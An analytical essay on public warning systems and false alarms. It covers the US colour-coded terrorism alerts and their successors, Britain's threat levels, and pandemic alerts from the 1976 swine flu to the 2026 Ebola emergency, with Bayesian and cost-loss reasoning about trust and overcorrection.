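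The fullest account of how officials set threat levels is in *Communication Protocols and Risk Communication Principles* (2004), a review by GAO, the audit agency of Congress. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) told the auditors that they considered whether information about a threat was credible and backed up by other evidence, how specific or imminent the threat was, and how bad the consequences could be. They called the process "inherently judgmental and subjective", and the department had not written its procedures down.

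In *Color Bind* (2007), the political scientists Shapiro and Cohen contrast this with a federal plan of January 2001, which specified what kind of intelligence would trigger each level of alert. They also note that the new scale mixed the probability of an attack with its severity. An orange alert could mean that a small attack was likely, or that a catastrophic one was still unlikely but slightly more likely than usual.

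| Orange alert | Where it applied | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| September 10–24, 2002 | Whole country | First anniversary of September 11 |
| February 7–27, 2003 | Whole country | Weeks before the Iraq war |
| March 17–April 16, 2003 | Whole country | Start of the Iraq war |
| May 20–30, 2003 | Whole country | Long list of possible targets |
| December 21, 2003–January 9, 2004 | Whole country | Holiday season |
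| From August 1, 2004 | Financial firms in and around New York and in Washington | Named buildings |
| July 7–August 12, 2005 | Public transport | Bombings in London |
| From August 10, 2006 | Air travel (red for flights from Britain) | Arrests in London over a plot |

Only federal civilian agencies had to follow the colour-coded scale. It was voluntary for states, cities, companies and the public, and no colour came with a list of things to do. The designers expected agencies and local governments to write their own plans for each level within a year, but most never did. Schneier, in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, contrasts the colours with DEFCON, the US military's five-level scale, under which every unit has specific procedures to carry out when the level changes.

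When DHS did give advice, it was often odd. In May 2003 the department listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, bridges, tunnels, subways and banks as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. That December it raised the threat level to orange and told people to go ahead with their holiday travel. Kenneth Allen, who ran a group that campaigned for better public warnings, asked Congress why nobody needed to change their behaviour if the threat was serious.

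### What an orange alert cost

Nobody knows what an orange alert cost the country, but there were two large estimates. In March 2003 the US Conference of Mayors put the cost to cities at $69.5 million a week, but only 145 of its 1,185 members replied, and each used its own method to calculate costs. A director at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, put the national cost at $1 billion a week by dividing the budget of a wartime security operation by the number of weeks it lasted. GAO thought neither figure was reliable enough to draw conclusions from.

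GAO's own figures are smaller and vary widely. One federal agency spent about $190 extra a day, while another spent up to $3.7 million. Local governments' claims for the 40 days of orange alert in the spring of 2003 came to $2,800 in one state and $28 million in another. Most of the money went on overtime for police and guards. The figures leave out equipment, training and the work that officers would otherwise have done.

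Rural communities had the least reason to pay, because terrorists were very unlikely to choose any one of them and the federal government reimbursed mainly the most threatened cities. By the cost-loss calculation, many rural communities were right to do little.

Responses to the alerts fell over time. Police in Phoenix worked twelve-hour shifts during the first orange alert but took no such steps for later ones. Utah raised its state level for the first alert but stayed at yellow after that. In polls from 2003, 73% of Americans could name the current level and 57% thought the system gave useful information, but only 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert.

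Shapiro and Cohen attribute the decline mostly to distrust and a lack of money. Spending data suggest that falling effort is only partly a sign of disbelief, at least among federal agencies. Of the 15 agencies that reported costs for both the first and last of the three alerts GAO studied, 11 spent less per day on the last one. Five of the 11 said they had permanently improved their security, so they had less to add during an alert. Only three said they had taken fewer measures, and one of those explained that better information had let it choose the right ones.

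### Why nobody could check an alert

An orange alert meant a "high risk of terrorist attacks" and usually gave no place or date. If no attack followed, there might have been no plot, extra police might have scared the plotters off, or the plotters might still have been waiting. Even an attack would not necessarily have shown that the warning was right. A bomb in Seattle during an alert based on intelligence about New York would have seemed to confirm the warning, although officials had been wrong about the threat.

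According to Shapiro and Cohen, none of the alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities broke up a terrorist cell. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them. The system's false alarm ratio could therefore be almost anything. FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report* noted in 2009 that the level had never dropped to blue or green, the two lowest levels, so yellow had become the default. Airlines were still at orange in November 2010, more than four years after the London arrests.

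People learn to trust a good alarm by finding out when it was right, as the students sorting faulty products did. Terrorism alerts gave no such feedback, so people judged them by other things, such as how officials behaved.

Shapiro and Cohen use Bayes' rule to show why both vagueness and distrust reduce the response. The chance of an attack, given an alert, is

P(attack | alert) = P(alert | attack) × P(attack) / P(alert).

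Suppose that attacks occur in 1% of months, and that the government issues an alert before 80% of attacks and in 5% of months without an attack. A listener who hears an alert should then raise their estimate of the chance of an attack from 1% to about 14%. If the listener suspects officials of issuing alerts for political reasons in another 10% of the months without an attack, the estimate should rise only to about 5%. Suspicion alone lowers the listener's estimate by almost two thirds, even if no alert has yet proved false.

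Each listener also wants to know the chance of being the target. If all the targets the alert covers are equally likely to be attacked, that is the chance of an attack divided by the number of targets.

| | Alert covers 1,000 possible targets | Alert names 3 buildings |
|---|---|---|
| Listener trusts the warner | 1 in 7,200 | 4.6% |
| Listener suspects politics | 1 in 19,600 | 1.7% |

The broad alert is useless to an owner who should act only when the chance of an attack is above 2%, even if the alert is honest. The narrow alert is worth acting on, but only if the owner trusts the warner.

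Making every alert specific has drawbacks, however. It may expose an informant, and owners of buildings the alert does not name will relax, so terrorists can switch to those. The group that bombed Bali in 2002 had first considered the US embassy in Jakarta, found it well guarded, and chosen easier targets. Shapiro and Cohen therefore prefer to build trust in the procedure. They propose that DHS agree in advance with states and companies on what each will do at each level and how strong the evidence must be before DHS asks for it, with stronger evidence required for more expensive measures. A company asked to take an expensive measure could then infer that the intelligence was serious without seeing it. The idea is sensible, but the original design also depended on local governments helping to write plans, and they had other priorities. Shapiro and Cohen would make federal grants conditional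 on taking part.

### Alerts and elections

In February 2003, officials first gave the public a reason to suspect their motives. The government lowered the threat level from orange to yellow, and an anonymous official told reporters that this would leave room to raise it when the Iraq war began, without going to red. The official wanted to avoid a panic, not to win votes, but this meant that the level depended on something other than the threat.

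On August 1, 2004, three months before a presidential election, Ridge announced the alert for financial firms. Howard Dean, who had sought the Democratic nomination, said on CNN the same day that President Bush played the terrorism card whenever something went badly for him. A poll that week found that 40% of Americans thought increases in the level were at least partly political. This was the most specific alert so far and the only one with a public link to later arrests. The stronger evidence did not protect it from suspicion, because the public knew an election was near and could not see the evidence.

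Robb Willer, then a doctoral student at Cornell University, had already found that such alerts could help a president. The Cornell Daily Sun's *Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval* (2004) describes how Willer compared 26 terrorism warnings reported in the *Washington Post* between February 2001 and May 2004 with 131 Gallup polls from the same period. After a warning, Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 points, allowing for the economy and other major events. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose, which is hard to explain if people were judging only his work against terrorism.

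Davis and Silver, using national and Michigan surveys from late 2001 to mid-2004, found instead that Orange alerts generally made people more worried about another attack but had no effect on presidential approval. The studies counted different warnings, since Willer included many that did not change the colour. An effect of under three points is also easy to miss in occasional surveys. A small, short-lived boost in approval seems plausible but not certain, and neither study shows whether officials timed alerts to get it.

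Rose McDermott and Philip Zimbardo, in *The Psychological Consequences of Terrorist Alerts* (2006), argue that alerts without clear advice make people anxious and do little to make them safer. Davis and Silver's finding about worry fits the claim about anxiety. Zimbardo had suggested in 2003 that alerts might also serve to shield officials from blame after an attack and to help the party in power by keeping terrorism in the news.

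Ridge later gave the suspicion more support. In May 2005, after leaving office, he said that "some people were really aggressive about raising it" on evidence that his department found weak. His memoir, *The Test of Our Times* (2009), says that Attorney General John Ashcroft and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld argued for raising the level on the last weekend before the 2004 election, just after Osama bin Laden had released a video. Ridge wondered whether security or politics lay behind the proposal. He opposed it, and the level stayed at yellow.

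Frances Townsend, the White House adviser who had chaired the discussion, said that nobody had talked about politics. Spokesmen for Ashcroft and Rumsfeld rejected the account, and Ridge himself soon complained that people were reading too much into the passage. The memoir describes an increase that did not happen, so it can't show that any actual alert was political. A new bin Laden video might also worry an honest official. But a president's appointees controlled the level, an alert might benefit the president, and the evidence was secret, so even officials who had acted properly could not prove it.

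DHS also departed from its own rule for raising the threat level. In September 2003 it had decided to do so only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. After the London bombings of July 2005, Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, raised the level for public transport to orange while saying that there was no specific, credible information about such an attack. Five weeks later he lowered it because there was no specific threat. Australia, which also had a public scale, left its level unchanged after the bombings.

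### The 2009 review and the system that replaced the colours

In July 2009 a new homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, gave a task force 60 days to review the scale. Its leaders were William Webster, a former director of both the FBI and the CIA, and Townsend, who publicly disputed Ridge's memoir a few weeks later. Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reports that the members still considered a national warning system essential, but wanted three levels instead of five and a narrow focus for each alert. In findings published by Security Debrief, they described the public's attitude as indifference at best and at worst a "disturbing lack of public confidence". They could not agree on whether to keep the colours.

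In April 2011, Napolitano replaced the color-coded levels with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which has no standing level. DHS issues an alert only when it has credible information about a threat. An "elevated" alert warns of a credible threat, and an "imminent" alert warns of one that is also specific and about to happen. Each alert is supposed to describe the threat, the places or industries at risk and the steps people should take. It expires on a set date unless the secretary extends it.

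Under the old colour scale, an official had to decide to lower the threat level and could expect blame if an attack followed, so leaving it alone was safer. With an expiry date, an alert ends unless an official acts to extend it and gives a reason.

### Whether the later bulletins kept to the design

DHS issued no alerts under the new system for more than four years. Grossman (2015) observed in *The Problem of Warning* that the old system had lacked credibility and the new one had not been used since its launch. Perhaps no threat met the standard for an alert. But a system that issues no alerts cannot build a track record, and officials still wanted a way to talk about general dangers.

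In December 2015 DHS therefore added a third type of message, the bulletin, for times when it has no specific threat to report. This restored the general warning that the 2011 design had removed. Mayer (2015), in *Back to the future on security alerts*, recalled that users of the old colour-coded levels had struggled to tell a significant risk from a high or severe one. The bulletin soon became the system's usual message, and DHS appears never to have issued an elevated or imminent alert.

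The bulletins still had expiry dates, but for years DHS replaced each one as it ran out. By late 2017 it described the bulletin as a way to highlight a "continuing" threat. When DHS reissued one in January 2020, CISA's *DHS Releases NTAS Bulletin* (2020), a notice from the federal cybersecurity agency, opened by stating that there was no specific, credible threat. A January 2021 bulletin required no action from airports, according to AAAE's *DHS Issues NTAS Bulletin on Heightened U.S. Threat Environment* (2021), a note to airport managers. In 2022 Security Magazine counted the seventh bulletin since January 2021.

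In December 2020 DHS listed no current advisories, because the last bulletin had expired without a replacement. A crowd attacked the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, and DHS issued its next bulletin three weeks later. People can take a lapsed warning as an all clear, so an agency needs to be confident in its reasons before letting one expire. This experience may help explain why DHS renewed its bulletins so steadily afterwards.

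The bulletin of June 22, 2025, issued after American strikes on Iran, came closer to the original idea. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) gave an expiry date of September 22 and called low-level cyber attacks by pro-Iranian activists "likely". Someone could check that prediction because the bulletin specified a kind of attack and a three-month period. It also said that hackers working for the Iranian government "may" attack American networks, a claim that would be true whether or not they did.

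In 2026 officials mostly issued warnings outside the advisory system. When the United States and Israel began a new military operation against Iran on February 28, DHS issued no bulletin. Charles Sowell, a former intelligence official, noted in HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) that a lapse in funding had left the advisory website unattended since February 17. Pergram (2026) reports in *Lawmakers scramble as FISA fight comes at the worst possible time* that in June Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin called the terrorism threat level the highest ever seen. Mullin may have been right, but listeners could not check the claim, because the advisory system no longer has a level that can be compared with earlier years. They could also easily suspect a motive, because Congress was fighting over surveillance powers that had just expired.

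Other warnings reached the public through reporters who had seen internal bulletins. In September, before the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) described a federal document saying that foreign groups continued to encourage attacks. The same day, a DHS spokesperson described "a heightened and increasingly complex terrorism threat environment" but gave no place or date. Officials also said that in a year and a half the FBI had arrested at least 16 people in the United States on suspicion of involvement in al-Qaeda or Islamic State plots to kill Americans. That figure was useful because courts will test the allegations, so the public can eventually learn whether the threat was real.

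### The British levels

At first, the British government assigned terrorism threat levels to regions and industries but shared them only with officials, police and companies that ran essential services. British officials told GAO that they wanted to protect their sources, avoid alerting terrorists, and spare the public anxiety about threats it could do nothing to reduce. They would warn the public only of a specific, credible danger.

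The British government has published the national threat level since August 2006. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, based at the security service MI5, sets the level for international terrorism without needing ministers' approval. Its specialists come from the intelligence agencies, police and government departments. The five levels run from low to critical, and each describes only how likely an attack is. "Severe", for example, means that an attack is highly likely. The government decides separately what protective measures to take. The levels therefore don't mix probability with severity, as the American system did, and the experts can raise the level without also ordering expensive measures.

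Independent experts can still be wrong. In May 2005 the centre lowered the threat level, which was then secret, and six weeks later suicide bombers killed 52 people in London. The levels are also vague. "Severe" means that an attack is "highly likely", but it gives no time period, so nobody can say when it has proved false. In the first fifteen years after the level was made public, it never fell below the middle step, "substantial".

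The separation should protect against the suspicion that the American alerts attracted, and May 2017 provides a rough test. After a bomber killed 22 people at a concert in Manchester, the centre raised the level to critical, 16 days before a general election. Theresa May, the prime minister, announced the change and attributed it to the centre, which lowered the level four days later, still before the vote. Her opponents attacked her record on police numbers and not the timing of the alert, a much milder reaction than Ridge met in August 2004. But voters in 2017 had plain evidence of danger whoever set the level, because the bomb had already gone off and the police were looking for accomplices, while Ridge was warning of an attack that had not happened.

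A fair test would be to ask people in both countries the same question about political motives, after alerts of similar strength with no attack beforehand. Without that test, the claim that independent experts earn more trust is plausible but unproven. The claim also depends on the public knowing who decides, and in Britain a minister usually announces the level on television.

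## How a warning comes to look false after the fact: pandemic alerts

Health alerts are almost as hard to judge after the fact as terrorism warnings. The public rarely learns whether a terrorist plot existed, while it does eventually learn how many people fell ill and died from a disease. But the death toll doesn't show how many people would have died without the warning.

People tend to count two kinds of defensible warning as false alarms. Sometimes the precaution works and the harm never happens, which is the prevention paradox. Sometimes the event happens as predicted but does less damage than people expected.

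### The Year 2000 problem

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits. Engineers feared that on January 1, 2000, machines would read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate or stop, and governments warned of possible failures in power, banking and air traffic control. Estimates of worldwide spending on repairs start at about $300 billion. Few failures occurred when the date came. In one of the worst, a laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated mothers' ages and produced wrong Down's syndrome risk results for more than 150 pregnant women.

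Sceptics, among them the Australian economist John Quiggin, note that countries such as Italy and South Korea spent far less and fared about as well. Defenders reply that those countries used software that companies elsewhere had already repaired, and that programmers found many real faults during testing. Both points are fair, but neither settles the matter. A fault found in testing would have caused some trouble, but someone might have fixed it cheaply the next morning. Settling the question would require leaving some systems unrepaired and comparing them with similar repaired ones, which no bank would agree to do.

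Bayes' rule shows how little the absence of a disaster can reveal about whether a warning was right. Suppose someone thinks the warner is equally likely to be right or wrong. If the warner is right, disaster has a 90% chance without precautions, and if the warner is wrong, it has a 5% chance. Suppose also that no disaster follows.

| Share of disasters that precautions prevent | Chance of a quiet outcome if the warner is right | Chance of a quiet outcome if the warner is wrong | Belief that the warner was right, afterwards |
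|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 95% | 10% |
| Half | 55% | 97.5% | 36% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 99.75% | 49% |

A quiet outcome should ruin the warner's reputation if nobody took precautions, but it should leave belief almost where it began, at 50%, if nearly everybody took good ones. People who called the Year 2000 problem a hoax because nothing happened were overreacting, and so were officials who took the quiet as proof that they had been right. Better evidence has to come from records made before the repairs, or from places that took no precautions.

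### The swine flu that never came

In early 1976 flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and one of them died. Laboratories found that several had a strain related to the one scientists blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 675,000 Americans. Blood tests suggested more than 200 soldiers had caught it.

In March David Sencer, the head of the federal Center for Disease Control, told his superiors that there was a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu the following winter and that hardly anyone under 50 had immunity. Manufacturers needed months to grow the vaccine, so if the government waited for more evidence, the vaccine might not be ready in time. On March 24 President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country, and Congress provided $135 million for it.

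Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, and the programme stalled until Congress made the government liable for injuries. Vaccinations began on October 1. By then nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. More than 40 million people got the vaccine in ten weeks. After doctors reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves and can cause paralysis, the government halted the programme on December 16. Investigators eventually counted 532 cases among people who had recently had the vaccine, and roughly 1 in 20 of those patients died. They estimated the added risk at just under one case per 100,000 vaccinations.

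This was a false alarm. The vaccine didn't prevent a pandemic, because the virus had disappeared before anyone received a dose. The cost-loss threshold gives a rough answer to whether the warning was also a mistake. The flu pandemic of 1957 killed about 40 in every 100,000 Americans. In a similar pandemic, a vaccine that prevented half the deaths would save 20 per 100,000, while the side effect killed about 0.05 per 100,000. Counting deaths alone, vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.05 / 20, or 1 in 400. This calculation leaves out the money spent and the people who survived paralysis, so the true threshold was higher. Still, few flu experts in March would have put the chance as low as 1 in 400. By December, with no cases, the chance had dropped a long way, and stopping was also defensible.

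The new health secretary fired Sencer and asked two Harvard scholars, Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. In *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), they criticized the warning less than the way officials had tied decisions together. In March the government had decided both to make the vaccine and to give it to everyone, without setting a date or condition for reconsidering. It could have bought the vaccine, stored it and waited for a second outbreak. Sencer's side answered that flu can cross the country faster than clinics can vaccinate people. But storage was a real option, and the officials had not attached a probability to their "strong possibility", which made it hard for Ford to weigh storing the vaccine against giving it immediately.

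### A pandemic that turned out mild

The 2009 flu pandemic did happen. In April health authorities reported a new H1N1 flu virus in Mexico, and on June 11 the World Health Organization (WHO) declared a pandemic. This was the last of six phases on WHO's scale, and it required sustained community outbreaks in at least two WHO regions. Severity was not part of the definition, as *The swine flu vaccine, public attitudes, and researcher interpretations*, a review of qualitative research, explains. At the time, WHO thought the disease was about as severe as seasonal flu, except that it seemed to hit young and healthy people harder.

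WHO's phases left out severity because spread was easier to check. Laboratories can quickly confirm that a virus has reached another continent, but early figures on how deadly it is are often badly wrong. In one early report on hospital patients, 6.5% became critically ill and 41% of those died, which comes to nearly 3% of the patients. That figure is a poor guide to how deadly the virus was, because people with mild cases don't go to hospital. But most people wanted to know how dangerous the disease was, and they took "pandemic" to mean something like 1918. Until that May, a page on WHO's own website had described pandemics as causing enormous numbers of deaths. WHO removed the wording a few weeks before the declaration, and critics accused it of changing the definition to suit the virus. The formal phases had never required a high death toll, but few people had read them.

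On the day WHO declared the 2009 flu pandemic, its director general, Margaret Chan, said she expected it to be moderate in severity. That caveat got less attention than the word "pandemic". It also had less effect on spending, because some governments had signed vaccine contracts that took effect once WHO declared phase six, its highest alert level.

Those contracts made the next accusation more damaging. Cohen and Carter (2010) reported in the *British Medical Journal* that key scientists who advised WHO on pandemic planning had done paid work for drug companies that stood to gain from the advice, and that WHO had not disclosed this. WHO had also kept secret the names of everyone except the chair on the committee that advised Chan on the emergency. It said the secrecy protected members from industry influence (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010). As with the terrorism alerts before the 2004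 election, outsiders could not confirm or rule out the suspicion.

WHO appointed an outside committee under Fineberg, who had studied the 1976 affair, to review its response. Critics suspected this committee too, because 13 of its 29 members came from the same WHO bodies that had managed the pandemic. *Chan Denies Pharma Influence As WHO Review Proceeds* (Intellectual Property Watch, 2010) quotes Chan telling the committee that she had never seen "a shred of evidence" that industry profits influenced WHO's decisions. The committee opened its main sessions to governments and the press and published its draft conclusions for comment.

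According to AP (2011), the draft criticised the phases as "needlessly complex", the secrecy over the advisers, and the poor handling of their potential conflicts of interest. In its final verdict, the committee found no evidence of misconduct and concluded that public health concerns had motivated WHO, according to *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations*. In the preface to WHO's *Strengthening Response to Pandemics and Other Public-Health Emergencies* (2011), Fineberg wrote that "we were lucky this time" and that the world was ill-prepared for a severe pandemic. *Incidence, Severity and Impact of Influenza*, a report of a 2019 meeting, recounts that WHO also had to develop a consistent way of assessing how severe a flu outbreak is.

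The committee cleared WHO of corruption but found that its conduct had made corruption easy to suspect. A qualified acquittal that came two years late was unlikely to reach everyone who had heard the accusation.

The 2009 pandemic was also less mild than it seemed. By late February 2010 WHO had counted about 16,000 deaths, against the millions that historians attribute to the pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (2010) explains that these figures are not comparable, because the 16,000 included only deaths confirmed by a laboratory, while the historical figures are statistical estimates of all the extra deaths in a pandemic period. In 2012, after most people had made up their minds about the pandemic, researchers led by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated by a similar method that it had killed about 284,500 people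 worldwide, some 80% of them under 65.

### Whether people stopped taking flu vaccine

Vaccination figures suggest that the 2009 pandemic produced a cry-wolf effect, but only in some countries. *Low adherence to influenza vaccination campaigns* cites an Italian health official's complaint that few people, even among those at high risk, had taken part in the most recent flu campaign, and considers whether the pandemic was to blame. Italy had recorded 260 deaths from the new flu after a heavily publicised and expensive response. France had ordered 94 million doses and vaccinated less than a tenth of its people. The following winter, seasonal flu vaccination there fell from about 60% to about 52% among the groups most at risk.

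In the United States, seasonal vaccination rose slightly over the same period. Americans had heard the same WHO declaration, so the declaration alone cannot explain the fall in France. The French government's handling of the campaign, including its huge vaccine order and its use of mass vaccination centres that bypassed family doctors, probably mattered more. In Sweden and Finland, where many more people took the pandemic vaccine, researchers linked one brand to narcolepsy in children and teenagers, which gave parents a reason for caution unrelated to whether the pandemic warning had been a false alarm.

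### The alarm that governments ignored in 2020

On January 30, 2020, WHO declared the new coronavirus a public health emergency of international concern, the highest alert it had the legal power to issue. Scoop's *The Amended International Health Regulations And INB* reports that the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an expert group that reviewed the handling of COVID-19, believed many countries essentially did nothing until WHO used the word "pandemic" on March 11. The word had no legal force at the time because the International Health Regulations did not contain it.

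The Panel's timeline is right, but the word "pandemic" may not have caused governments to act. In the same weeks, hospitals in northern Italy ran out of intensive care beds, and other governments could see what was coming. They might have acted in mid-March whatever WHO had called the outbreak.

The memory of 2009 may have helped to delay them, and the best evidence for this comes from France. After the ridicule over its unused vaccine, the state let its reserve of protective masks run down from well over a billion to about 117 million surgical masks by early 2020. Officials had other reasons, including a change of policy that made employers responsible for their own supplies, but the memory of overspending probably played a part. The cry-wolf argument was also in circulation for doubters to use. *Systems Thinking About SARS-CoV-2*, from October 2020, holds that WHO had overestimated the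 severity of SARS, avian flu and the 2009 swine flu, partly because of its advisers' ties to drug companies, and that experts were repeating the error with COVID-19. But the paper doesn't show that any health minister believed this in February.

A good deal of evidence points the other way. In 2014 critics attacked WHO for declaring an emergency too late over Ebola in West Africa, where more than 11,000 people died. A government that went by the most recent big case would have concluded that WHO warned too late rather than too often. South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had also been through the 2009 pandemic, and they moved quickly in 2020. Their experience of deadlier coronaviruses set them apart, with SARS in 2003 and, in South Korea, MERS in 2015.

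Governments also had ordinary reasons to wait. On January 30 there were 98 confirmed cases outside China and no deaths. Closing schools and businesses on that evidence would have been very expensive, and a minister might reasonably have judged that the probability was below the threshold for doing so. That reasoning does not justify neglecting cheap precautions, as many governments also did. Ordering masks and building up testing were worth doing even at a low probability. The 2009 pandemic alert probably weakened preparations in some countries and gave sceptics an example to cite, but it looks like a minor cause of the inaction.

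### What a two-state alarm cannot express

Until recently, the International Health Regulations, the treaty that governs these alerts, let WHO say only whether an international emergency existed. WHO used the same label for polio, Zika and COVID-19. When its emergency committee first met over the coronavirus, on January 22 and 23, 2020, the members were divided, and some thought it was too early for an all-or-nothing measure. The committee asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. WHO declared an emergency a week later.

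When an alarm has only two states, the warner must either stay silent or issue the highest warning. With a low threshold, the alarm sounds so often that people can't tell a regional outbreak from a global disaster, but a high threshold makes it late. *Declaring A Health Emergency Is A 'Signal Of Failure'* (Cullinan, 2026) describes a late alarm for mpox, which WHO declared an emergency in 2022 and again in 2024. Els Torreele, who wrote an Independent Panel report on the disease, said that by 2023 cases were rising and a new variant was spreading through sexual contact, but "nobody was really listening until August 2024".

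Having more levels is no cure if they measure the wrong thing, as the six phases of 2009 showed.

| System | Levels | What raises the level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO flu phases, 2009 | Six | Geographic spread | A mild virus could reach the top |
| Regulations of 2005 | Emergency or none | An extraordinary event that threatens other countries and needs a joint response | Very different dangers got the same label |
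| Amended regulations, from September 2025 | None, emergency, pandemic emergency | For the top level, spread plus overloaded health systems and wide disruption | No official step below an emergency |

WHO's member states agreed the amendments in June 2024. Phelan and Gostin (2025), in *The International Health Regulations (Fourth Edition)*, explain that a pandemic emergency is a type of international emergency that must involve a communicable disease. The disease must be spreading widely in several countries, exceeding what health systems can cope with, causing substantial social or economic disruption, and requiring a coordinated international response across whole governments and societies. A disease that is only at risk of doing these things can also qualify. The definition in PAHO's official announcement, *World Health Assembly agreement reached on wide-ranging, decisive package of amendments*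 (2024), uses the stricter term "high risk".

The new rules thus account for severity through its consequences. The 2009 flu spread widely but did not overwhelm most health systems, so under them it would probably have stayed an ordinary emergency. COVID-19 would have been harder to classify on January 30, 2020. There were 98 cases outside China, so the director general would have had to argue that the risk was high enough, and might well have hesitated again.

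The amendments also address some of the complaints from 2009. The director general must tell all member countries who sits on the emergency committee, which WHO had already begun to do after the H1N1 controversy. Each emergency must end when the event no longer meets the definition. But the top level brings no separate powers, only a stronger signal.

Negotiators had also considered a draft that would have let WHO issue an "early action alert" for events short of an emergency, as Ravelo (2024) describes in *Will new global health rules help make the world safer?* Lawrence Gostin, a law professor at Georgetown University, wanted several such steps. He argued that by the time a pandemic emergency exists it is almost too late to act, and that gradual alerts would spare WHO from being accused of crying wolf. An earlier WHO review committee doubted that an intermediate level would help, because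 countries had failed to act on WHO's advice and a new label would not change that. The final text has no early action alert. The mpox case supports Gostin's view, since governments had nothing official to respond to in 2023, but countries' inaction in February 2020 supports the committee's.

The amended regulations came into force on September 19, 2025 (Burci 2026, *Introductory note to Int'l Health Regulations (2005)*). They do not bind every country. The United States and a few others formally rejected them, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty, according to the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries.

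### The first test of the new levels

WHO ended the mpox emergency in September 2025, the same month the new rules took effect. Its polio emergency, which dates from 2014, was still in force that year. A warning that lasts more than a decade resembles the American terrorism alert level, which never dropped below yellow.

The first new emergency under the amended rules came on May 17, 2026, over an outbreak of the Bundibugyo type of Ebola in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda. The Congolese province of Ituri had eight laboratory-confirmed cases and 246 suspected ones, and Kampala, the Ugandan capital, had two confirmed cases. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the director general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an international emergency but stated that the event did not meet the criteria for a pandemic emergency. Anderson (2026) points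 out in *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat* that this was the first such declaration made before the emergency committee had met. The committee agreed with him two days later and rated the risk high in the region and low worldwide.

The warning has proved justified. By November 17, 2026, the Democratic Republic of the Congo had 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), and the virus had also reached Kenya and Nigeria. Tedros reviewed the grading in August and kept it, as WHO (2026) reported after the committee's second meeting. In November he determined that the emergency was continuing.

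The extra level let WHO issue a serious alert over Ebola without suggesting another COVID-19, but it did not make governments follow the accompanying advice. WHO urged all countries to keep their borders open, yet the United States barred citizens of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Uganda and Sudan. The US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, complained that WHO had been "a little late", the opposite of the complaint about 2009.

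WHO said openly that the true number of infections was very uncertain and that the signs pointed to a much larger outbreak than the official count. When a follow-up test on a supposed case in Kinshasa came back negative, it corrected the statement and published the old and new wording side by side.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often worry that such frankness will put people off. *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* (Bollyky and Petersen, 2024) reviews COVID-19 research that partly supports this worry. When health authorities acknowledged a vaccine's side effects, fewer people were willing to take it, but people trusted the authorities more. Vague assurances that the vaccine was safe lowered both acceptance and trust. Earlier research likewise found that communicators who are open about uncertainty keep their audience's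 trust.

Being open about uncertainty therefore hurts an agency in the short run, and any benefit comes later. An agency that expects to give only one warning has a reason to overstate it, but one that will have to warn again next year has more to lose by overstating. A public that has heard about the uncertainty is also less likely to feel cheated if the event turns out mild. The research doesn't directly test this last claim, because it measures trust during a crisis and not after a false alarm. But the claim is consistent with the road-salting experiment, in which people who saw the probability of freezing complied more with the advice.

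How authorities express uncertainty also matters. People were more likely to comply when they knew exactly what to do, understood why it would help, and could afford to do it. An official can be clear while admitting uncertainty, for example by saying "we don't know how severe this will be, so we are ordering vaccine now and will decide in September whether to use it." Ford's advisers could have said much the same in 1976. Bollyky and Petersen add that people tire of restrictions as a crisis drags on, though less so when the epidemic is severe, and that they tolerate great hardship more easily if they can see how the restrictions will end.

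Most of this research comes from Europe and North America, and openness may work better where people already trust their government. In polarised places, opponents can use an admission of doubt against the government. Bollyky and Petersen therefore suggest that governments work through people the community already trusts. In Liberia in 2014, Ebola transmission began to fall after governments and aid groups recruited youth leaders, pastors and imams to check households for infected people.

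## How intelligence agencies swing between missed attacks and false alarms

Critics accused WHO of overreacting to flu in 2009 and of reacting too slowly to Ebola in 2014. Intelligence agencies have faced both complaints for much longer. After a false alarm, officials want stronger evidence before believing another warning, and after a missed attack they accept weaker evidence. Inquiries usually recommend ways to avoid the most recent mistake. This overcorrection makes the opposite mistake more likely.

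### Why one mistake leads to the opposite one

Changing the standard of evidence after a mistake makes sense only if the standard was wrong, and one mistake rarely shows that. In the tornado model described earlier, a forecaster who warns whenever the probability is above 10% will miss 25 tornadoes and raise 225 false alarms over 1,000 storms. That is the right policy for anyone whose precaution costs a tenth of the loss it prevents. If the forecaster raises the cut-off slightly after each false alarm and lowers it by the same amount after each miss, it will drift upwards, because false alarms are nine times as common. It will settle where the two mistakes are equally frequent, and the forecaster will then miss 57% of tornadoes. To keep the cut-off at 10%, the forecaster would have to move it nine times as far after a miss as after a false alarm.

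Intelligence agencies react more strongly to missed attacks than to false alarms, because people die in missed attacks and officials lose their jobs over them. But nobody works out how much stronger the reaction should be, and surprise attacks are so rare that a single one can shape an agency's habits for decades.

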